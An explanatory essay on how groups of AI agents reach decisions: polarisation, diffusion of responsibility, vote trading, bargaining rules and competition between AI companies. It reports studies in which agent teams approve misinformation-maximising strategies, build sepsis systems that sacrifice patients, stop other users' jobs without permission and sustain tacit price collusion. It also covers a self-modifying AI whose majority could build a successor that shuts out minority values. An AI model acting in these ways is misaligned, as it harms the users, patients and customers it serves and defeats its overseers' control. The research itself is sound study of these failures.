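The best-known way this happens is group polarisation. When members of a group already lean the same way, discussion tends to push them further in that direction. The social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni ran a classic experiment on this in 1969. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until the group agreed, and then rated them alone again. One common explanation is that people who lean the same way mostly raise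 arguments for that side, so everyone hears new reasons to go further.

In diffusion of responsibility, someone who would deal with a problem if they were alone may leave it to others who are present. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone having a seizure. According to a blog post by Pan (2026), 85% of those who thought they were the only witness stepped in, compared with 31% of those who believed that four other people could hear it.

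This doesn't always make the victim less safe. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one helps, about the same as with a lone witness. But five copies of one AI model may not decide independently. If they all react the same way, the chance that anyone helps could be close to 31%.

Voting can also strengthen a bias that copies of a model share. Suppose a model chooses a risky plan 80% of the time. If five copies choose independently, without communicating, and the majority wins, the group will choose the risky plan 94% of the time.

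### How would the transcripts differ?

In the council example, A supports the clinic only to get the bridge, and would be glad to see the clinic fail once the bridge was guaranteed. A polarised member, by contrast, has changed its mind and would vote the same way in a secret ballot.

| Explanation | What the messages contain | What each agent does alone | If the group decides only one issue |
|---|---|---|---|
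| Logrolling | Offers of support in return for support | Backs its own proposal and opposes the others | The excess disappears |
| Group polarisation | Arguments for the side that most members already favour | Takes a milder position on the same side | The excess remains |
| Diffusion of responsibility | No checks, or a warning that nobody follows up | Checks for problems and fixes them | The excess remains |
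| Shared bias | Similar answers from the start | Leans the same way as the group | The excess remains |

Messages may not be enough to identify a trade, because two agents could approve each other's work, each expecting approval in return, without writing this down. A better test is to remove one of the issues. If A stops supporting the clinic when the bridge is taken off the agenda, A was trading.

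### Do language-model agents polarise?

Liu and colleagues adapted the 1969 experiment for groups of four agents. On a scale from −3 to +3, the agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of +1.5. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating. If they polarised as human groups can, the average would rise.

It fell slightly instead, by 0.09 points on average across 24 set-ups using three models. In 21 of the 24, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents mostly compromised.

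Liu and colleagues then added instructions that theories of polarisation predict will strengthen it, but none clearly did. Telling agents to say what they really thought instead of settling for the middle raised the number of speaking turns per discussion from 2.5 to 6.2, but opinions stayed about where they were. The only clear effect came from telling agents that they would rather not delay the group, which lowered the final average by 0.23 points, as predicted.

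The discussions averaged only 2.5 turns among four agents, so some agents can't have spoken at all. That makes the result weak evidence about a committee that argues for hours, but the longer discussions didn't produce polarisation either. On this evidence, a designer shouldn't assume that agents will polarise just because people do.

Another of the team's simulations shows why researchers need to measure what agents do before they interact. Sixteen agents repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared project, changing groups each time. An instruction to do what the people around them were doing raised contributions by 1.76 credits. The increase was already there in the first round, before the agents had seen anyone else's choice. Without that first-round measurement, researchers could have mistaken it for cooperation spreading from agent to agent.

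### Drifting back to the model's own view

Discussion can also pull agents towards the answer their underlying model would give on its own. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 questions about the news. Each agent received some of the relevant facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority's answer after three rounds of discussion matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. The rate depended on the model, the type of question and who could talk to whom.

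Some of these matches would happen by chance. If the model and the group each said yes 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of questions even if their answers were unrelated. The lower figures are therefore weak evidence that the model's own view drives the group, and the higher ones are more convincing.

The groups also lost much of the information they started with. After three rounds on the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents that all talked to one another had dropped 68% of the important facts, compared with 19% for agents that didn't interact. This left the groups open to manipulation. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent false information and an opposing answer, 59% of the groups' final outputs contained the falsehood. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it could read the full article.

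So an outlier can influence a group without a veto, control of the agenda or anything to trade. The false information won support because other agents believed it. These agents had assigned positions, lost nothing by abandoning them, and had only one question to settle. The experiment therefore shows how agents persuade one another, but it doesn't show how they would bargain if they had something to lose by giving way.

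Similar agents can also harm a group by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents did better when they spread their requests across the available options. In one test, the researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 out of eight jobs when all nine agents had the same number, and 7.25 when each agent had a different number. The overall share of requests for the most closely tracked option was almost the same in both cases, so the gain came from agents in the same group choosing differently.

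### Throwing good money after bad

People often keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini does the same. Playing a finance executive, the model invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, was told that the division had done badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Working alone, it gave the failing division an average of only $4.65 million.

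Pairs of agents did much worse. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 cases when one agent decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 cases when the two decided jointly as equals.

If this result holds up, it is the most dramatic example here of a group going further than its members would alone. But at least one of the paper's figures must be wrong. The paper reports that the average share of money that went to one of the divisions was 46.2% for the unequal pairs and 99.2% for the equal ones, exactly the same as the escalation rates. These shares would average about 73%, yet the paper's overall figure is 48.7%.

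The model could also escalate without a partner. In another test, Barkett and colleagues told the model that it had championed the failing division for more than twenty years, that its stock options depended on the division, and that it was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model put an average of 69% of a $50 million budget into that division.

The members of each pair did not have opposed goals. They worked for the same company and had one budget to divide, so neither had a separate project that needed the other's support.

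### Small changes, different decisions

A committee can also reach a surprising decision because its discussions are unstable. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy problems, each with three options, for 20 rounds per problem. In one version, the researchers removed all randomness, so a committee given the same text always produced the same discussion. When they then changed the wording or formatting of each problem without changing its meaning, the committees often reached a different decision.

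The researchers also ran committees on commercial models, using the same text each time and the setting that should produce the least random variation. They tracked how far apart the committees' average preferences drifted. For one health-policy problem, their estimates imply the following growth between rounds 3 and 20:

| Committee | Growth in the distance between runs |
|---|---|
| One model, no special roles | 1.5 times |
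| One model, different roles | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no special roles | 5.0 times |
| Several models, different roles | 2.4 times |

The agents' roles included defending rights, welfare, equity and security, so they could come into conflict. But each committee made a single choice, so its members had little to trade. Shimao and colleagues gave agents a shorter memory of earlier arguments in four problems, and the drift decreased in all four. This suggests that agents amplify small differences by repeatedly responding to what the group has already said.

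An unstable committee, one that picks different options on different days, may be no more extreme on average than a single agent. The result matters more for how researchers should test for logrolling. If they compared a single discussion where agents could trade with a single one where they couldn't, they might mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of trading, so they would need many runs of each.

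### Teams that behave worse than their members

The strongest evidence of harmful group decisions comes from teams that share a goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy had to write business proposals for problems based on US enforcement actions against companies, for conduct such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

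With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but most of the gap remained when the researchers left refusals out.

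Some agents did object. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agents that were willing to continue produced the final proposal. A group can become more extreme this way even if no agent changes its position.

In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. This would look like half of a logroll in a voting record, but Shen and colleagues describe it as deference and don't mention anything the colleague got in return.

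The problem doesn't affect every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and on the sepsis task, but it was as large as before on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

The researchers came closest to testing conflicting goals when they varied the consultancy's membership, giving some agents ordinary instructions and telling others to ignore ethics. The organisations with the best combinations of business and ethics scores often had only one kind of agent. This suggests that mixed groups tended to miss solutions that would have scored higher on both, although the researchers don't report whether the agents bargained.

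### Whose job is it to check?

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the sepsis task either to one agent or to a project manager and eight coders. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The system had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. But 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so no design could meet both goals.

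The teams sacrificed safety much more often. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' systems had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than that of systems built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models do not always have larger gaps. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

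The coders couldn't message one another, so they could hardly have struck deals. If the single agent's design shows what each member of the team would have chosen alone, then nine copies of the same model all preferred one outcome but together produced another that was far from it. That would be an out-of-range outcome without any trading. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent responsible for one part of a system may think it should stick to that part, even if it would have designed the whole system differently.

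Srinivasan and colleagues think this is largely what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, systems built by single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than those built by teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

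That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but the judging may have been biased. Another model judged which behaviours had occurred in each run, and it already had the number of cases the finished system had missed. It had to support its judgements with quotations, but having that number could still have led it to search more thoroughly for failures in the bad runs. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

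The explanation resembles the idea that parties in a cabinet take more risks when voters can't tell which of them to blame, although these agents seem to have neglected the problem without thinking about blame. It also fits the finding that putting one agent in charge of safety helped more reliably than having agents review each other's work.

The safety goal conflicted with the business goal, but as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, no agent on the team had a goal that opposed another agent's. So we can't infer from the gap what would happen if, say, one agent's only goal was to save money and another's was to save patients.

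### Agents with different users

Of all these studies, only *Worse Together* consistently gave agents different people to serve, and so real reasons to bargain.

| Study | Did the agents' goals conflict? | Could they trade across issues? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, on polarisation | No, they only had different opinions | No, they had one question |
| Wan and colleagues | They had opposing answers but no stake in them | No, they had one question |
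| Barkett and colleagues, on pairs | No | Hardly, they had one budget |
| Shimao and colleagues | Perhaps, in committees with roles | Hardly, they had one choice |
| Shen and colleagues | Only in some consultancies | Possibly |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | No | Possibly, but the basic team had no messages |
| *Worse Together* | Yes | Yes |

In one of its environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. The researchers measured how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved:

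| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

The agents in the bottom row couldn't talk, so they had no way to negotiate, and bad deals can't explain their results. Teams that could talk did better, but still worse than the single agent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

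Other agents took what they wanted without offering anything in return. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. The total achieved was usually higher in runs with such interference, but the users whose jobs the agents had cut were worse off.

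Talking did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't message one another and 70% when they could. The researchers report that when Opus 5 agents failed, they had usually booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. If bad bargains had caused the drop, the failures should instead have involved agents giving up appointments in return for something.

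The researchers did not set out to count trades, so they may have missed some.

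## Which decision rules prevent harmful trades, and at what cost?

The designer of a composite system may not know whether its components will trade support, but can usually choose the rule they decide by. The six bills that Ada, Ben and Cleo sponsor can be used to compare rules. Each bill gives its sponsor *b* points and takes 2 from each of the other two members, so passing all six hurts everyone if *b* is 3 and helps everyone if *b* is 5. An ideal rule would block the bills in the first case and pass them in the second.

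### Four rules, six bills

| Rule | Each member's payoff, *b* = 3 | Each member's payoff, *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each bill, no trades | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote on each bill, every pair trades | −2 | 2 |
| One vote on the whole package, with a veto for each member | 0 | 2 |
| A random member decides each bill, no trades | −2/3 on average | 2/3 on average |

A ban on trading prevents a harmful trade when *b* is 3, but it also blocks a beneficial one when *b* is 5. Free trading allows both trades. Only the package veto blocks the harmful trade and allows the beneficial one.

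When *b* is 3, each bill takes one more point from the other two members combined than it gives its sponsor, so any package leaves at least one member worse off, and that member vetoes it. When *b* is 5, all six bills can pass together, but the veto stops two members from passing a package at the third's expense. Ada and Ben would each gain 6 from a package of their own four bills, but Cleo would lose 8 and veto it.

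The 2 in the table is based on the assumption that members agree whenever they would all gain, but real groups may not. Vetoes can lead to deadlock, and GPT-4.1 agents that needed everyone's consent usually failed to propose the plan that would have helped them all.

Under the random draw, each member has a one-in-three chance of deciding any given bill. A bill passes only if its sponsor is drawn, so average payoffs are a third of what they would be if all six bills passed. Members can still gain by trading. If Ada and Ben each promise to pass one of the other's bills if drawn to decide it, those two bills pass two times in three, and each trader gains (*b* − 2)/3 on average. When *b* is 3 and every pair makes such a deal, the average payoff falls from −2/3 to −4/3.

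### Choosing among good deals

A package veto doesn't determine which deal to choose when several would help everyone. Nash bargaining picks the deal with the largest product of the members' gains over the fallback. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal that gives two bargainers 4 points each with one that gives them 2 and 6. Both deals total 8 points, but the products are 16 and 12, so Nash bargaining picks the even split.

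The rule doesn't require the components' payoffs to be on a common scale. Multiplying all of one component's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged, so a component can't get more by claiming that everything matters more to it. It could still lie about which issues it cares about most, or about how well it would do without a deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. If theory *i* has credence *p*ᵢ, values option *x* at *u*ᵢ(*x*) and values the fallback at *d*ᵢ, the best option has the highest value of:

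(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

Moral theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible fallbacks: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that picks which theory to follow with probability equal to the credence in it, or something chosen independently of the theories, such as doing nothing.

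The choice of fallback can decide the outcome under Nash's rule. For example, a theory with 99% credence might prefer option A to option B by one point, while a theory with 1% credence prefers B by one point. If the fallback is as bad for each theory as its less preferred option, the rule recommends a lottery that gives B a 1% chance. If the fallback is instead 100 points worse than B for the first theory and still equal to A for the second, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula selects B with certainty. The first theory then gains at least 100 points over the fallback under either option, so giving up one more point hardly reduces the weighted product of gains that the rule maximizes.

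The outlier drives that outcome, even though the rule usually favours compromise. As in the earlier example of the moderate and the outlier, the side that can better withstand a breakdown has the advantage.

The fallback can also preserve an earlier harm. Suppose *b* is 3 and Ada's and Ben's four bills are already in force, so Ada and Ben have 2 points each and Cleo has −8. No other package gives both Ada and Ben at least 2 points, so Nash's rule keeps Cleo at −8.

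Nash bargaining also doesn't discourage gambles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor torn between two moral theories, one favoring charities for people and the other charities for animals. Each theory's gains rise in proportion to the money spent on its cause. Nash's rule can recommend splitting the budget, but it rates a weighted coin toss that sends everything to one charity equally well. They count this against the approach, because people who want to split their donations usually don't want to gamble instead. A designer worried about high-magnitude actions would therefore need to add a separate limit on risk.

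### One big decision or many small ones?

Another of their examples shows how much depends on which decisions are bundled together. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to two theories:

| Combined choice | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
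| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the two decisions separately, Nash's rule has her toss a coin for each, and both theories get 0 on average. If she treats them as one decision, with the worst result among the efficient options as the fallback, the rule selects the second row and both theories get 9. This is a logroll, because the utilitarian theory gives way on killing, which matters less under that theory, in exchange for its choice of charity.

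Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious problem, because nobody can plan a whole life as a single decision and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should bundle whatever it can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, so she should. This is reasonable for a person, but an AI system might be able to decide on thousands of actions at once, which would give its components far more to trade.

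Maximising a weighted sum of payoffs, as a merged agent does, prevents harmful trades when the issues are separate. With equal weights, each bill adds *b* − 4 to the sum, so the rule blocks all six bills when *b* is 3 and passes them when *b* is 5, whether it takes them together or one by one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of this rule to Nash bargaining. The drawback is that somebody must decide how one member's points compare with another's. If the scale is wrong, one member's enormous stakes can outweigh everyone else's.

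### A parliament of moral theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. A person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, suggest new options or agree to back a compromise. They then decide by proportional chances voting, the random-ballot lottery that Ngo borrowed for his subagents.

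Supporters of a moral parliament see vote trading as an advantage. A theory can't gain more influence by treating every decision as momentous, because its number of delegates is fixed by the credence assigned to it. But if several decisions come up together, its delegates can concede the ones it considers minor in return for support on the ones it considers important.

The lottery is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. In an ordinary vote, a bloc with 51 of 100 delegates wins every motion and has no reason to offer the others anything. When the chance of winning is proportional to votes, the other 49 delegates have a 49% chance of getting their way, so the majority gains by finding an option that both sides can accept.

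Newberry and Ord illustrate this with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about vertebrates and want the linguine, ten care about all animals and want the curry, and twenty object only to pork. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it, though they say the example is too loosely specified to prove that they would.

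A lottery can also select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. They admit that members of a real parliament would realize, at least over time, that no lottery takes place. Components that remember past results could realize this too, and a majority that did so would no longer need to make concessions.

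In an online discussion of an earlier version of the parliament, participants found further problems with this trick and with the parliament itself:

- Delegates who expect a lottery have little reason to unite behind one option. Suppose 40 delegates support X, while the other 60 think it vital to avoid X but split evenly between three nearly identical alternatives. In a real lottery, X would lose 60% of the time. If the most votes win, X beats each alternative by 40 to 20.
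- If there is only one decision and no compromise option, the delegates have nothing to trade. Under majority rule, a slightly more probable theory then wins, even if the other theory has far more at stake.
- Delegates might make threats, for example by adopting a terrible policy in order to bargain it away. The parliament works as intended only if its designer can rule this out.
- An AI system run by such a parliament might design its own successor, and a majority could vote for a successor that represents only the majority's values. Delegates could agree beforehand never to support such a plan, but one that expected to be first to shut the others out might refuse to sign.

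The last problem is the most serious for a composite system that can modify itself, because proportional chances protect a minority only while it still has seats.

### Protecting someone without a vote

All these rules are based only on the members' interests. Suppose *b* is 5 and there is a principal who has no vote. In one version the principal loses nothing from the bills, and in another the principal loses 3 points from each. The members' payoffs are the same in both versions, so a rule based only on those payoffs must produce the same result. If it passes all six bills when they are harmless, it also passes them when the principal loses 18 points, three times the members' combined gain. A rule that always rejected the bills would protect the principal, but would also reject them when they were harmless.

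This holds no matter how fair the rule is to the members. The principal loses 18 under both the package veto and Nash bargaining, the same as under free trading. If nobody trades, the random draw passes two bills on average and the principal loses 6. The principal loses nothing under the ban on trades. A rule can protect the principal without blocking good deals only if it takes the principal's losses into account.

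The most direct way to prevent harmful trades is to give the principal a veto over the whole package. A principal who stood to lose 18 would use it. But a principal who stood to lose only 3 might use it too, even though the members would gain 6 between them. Forgoing that gain is a real loss if the components represent other people.

The veto also depends on what the principal knows, and components that benefit from a deal have no reason to point out its harms. The principal could have another component check deals, much as coalition partners review one another's bills in parliament. That component must not need anything from the ones it checks, or it can trade its approval for what it needs. Like any veto, the principal's veto blocks only packages that are worse than the fallback.

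A **limit on total side effects** doesn't require the principal to judge each deal. Suppose the limit is a total loss of 9 points for the principal, which allows three of the six bills. If each member can also veto the package, they will pass one bill for each member. Each member then gains 1 point instead of 2, and the principal's loss is halved. The limit must apply to the total, because a limit of 3 points per bill would let all six through.

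A cap covers only what the designer thought to measure. In the example of the discount campaign and the spare servers, a spending limit would restrain both projects, but it wouldn't stop the two components from agreeing to use up the staff's time instead. A cap on one kind of harm gives components a reason to look for deals that cause another kind.

**Separate votes on unrelated issues.** Voting on each issue separately rules out packages, but components can still promise each other votes. Ada, Ben and Cleo voted on each bill separately and still ended up at −2 by trading votes. To stop that, the designer would also have to keep components from communicating, or from seeing how the others voted. If this works, it also prevents good trades. The members get 0 instead of 2 when *b* is 5, and Jenny's theories get 0 instead of 9.

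Assigning two decisions to different components makes most sense when trading one for the other has no legitimate purpose. For example, a component that reviews code shouldn't also vote on how much computing time the programmer gets.

### Can competition replace oversight?

The last three remedies require someone to design limits or check the components. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether competition between AI companies could protect a user even if none of the companies' models shares the user's goals.

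In the main example, a doctor consults medical models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drugs. If one company's gain from a sale equals its rivals' loss, averaging the companies' goals cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's goal. Mathematically, the doctor's utility function lies in the convex hull of the companies' utility functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

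The match need not be exact. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be company *i*'s utility when the user takes action *a* and the true state of the world is *y*, and let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility. The condition is that some constant *c* and some weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to one, satisfy the following for every action and state:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

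Collina and colleagues analyze a version of their setup in which each company first commits to a fixed way of answering, and the user then evaluates all the models and relies on the best one. They prove that in any equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing only its own model, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model.

The case where ε is zero can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the user were doing worse than with an aligned model. Any company could then win the user by offering an aligned one. In equilibrium no company wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. But the user's utility is a weighted average of the companies' utilities, so the user must also like the present outcome at least as much, which contradicts the assumption. The user doesn't need to know the weights, because they appear only in the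 proof.

Advisers with opposite biases can still mislead the user if they don't respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, the user must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor's model and a defence lawyer's model each act as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor's model reveals nothing, because the user would convict anyway. The defence model clears every innocent defendant but also half of the guilty ones. The user's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if every verdict were right, even though the two advisers' goals add up exactly to the user's.

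#### How realistic are the assumptions?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models can come close to a user's goals. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios, then score them again under each of 100 rewordings of the instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of scores had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. In a similar test against people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. A weighted average also beat the best single model at matching people's answers to opinion polls.

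The first two tests are favourable to the theory, because rewordings of one prompt are likely to err in different directions. But companies may share a bias. If they all want users to spend more time with their models, no weighted average of their goals will remove that bias.

The theorem also assumes that companies reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game, that they commit to fixed models, and that the user can evaluate those models correctly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is highly stylised and that AI agents that change over time would need a different analysis.

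Their basic setup has a single user. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), covers many users with different goals. If companies can tailor a model to each user, a similar condition protects every user. If each company must offer everyone the same model, in some equilibria the models reveal almost nothing useful. A company may hold back information that would help all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

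#### What happens if the companies make deals?

The theorem covers only companies that change their models one at a time, but the same averaging argument gives some protection against deals. If a deal on a single task leaves every company better off than the aligned outcome would, it can leave the user worse off by at most 2ε. A deal that harms the user by more than 2ε must therefore hurt some company on that task, and that company will want something in return.

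A logroll can provide it. Suppose two companies each make one drug for heart disease and one for diabetes. Company 2's heart drug and company 1's diabetes drug are better for the patients in question, but the doctor relies on the models to learn this.

| Drug the doctor prescribes | Company 1 | Company 2 | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart: company 1's (worse) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart: company 2's (better) | 0 | 5 | 2 |
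| Diabetes: company 1's (better) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Diabetes: company 2's (worse) | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The condition holds exactly for each disease on its own. For heart disease, the weights are 1/4 for company 1 and 3/4 for company 2, and for diabetes they are reversed. Competition therefore leads the doctor to the better drug for both diseases, giving each company 5 points and the doctor 4. But if the companies agree that company 2 will recommend the worse heart drug and company 1 the worse diabetes drug, each company gets 7 and the doctor gets nothing.

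The theorem doesn't cover this deal, because no single set of weights works for both diseases. Each company could gain 5 by breaking its promise while the other kept its own, so they would need a contract or repeated dealings to sustain the deal. A third company that wanted the better drugs to win could ruin it by offering an honest model.

Pricing experiments give some idea of whether AI agents could sustain such an arrangement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of similar agents that cared about future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents generally weakened this tacit collusion. That is encouraging because the convex-hull condition also depends on variety. Differences in model size alone did not weaken it, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's lead. Telling agents not to collude brought prices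 close to cost in most pairings.

How well agents collude also depends on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) measured collusion on an index where 0 stands for competition and 1 for monopoly. Markets made up entirely of one model's agents averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Despite their negative score, the GPT agents charged more on average than a monopolist would. They mostly followed one another's prices without calculating profits.

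These experiments show that agents can keep up an arrangement that hurts the customer without signing a contract, which is what the two drug companies would need to do. They don't test the theorem itself. Sellers all want to be paid more, so a buyer's wish for low prices lies outside the convex hull of their goals from the start.
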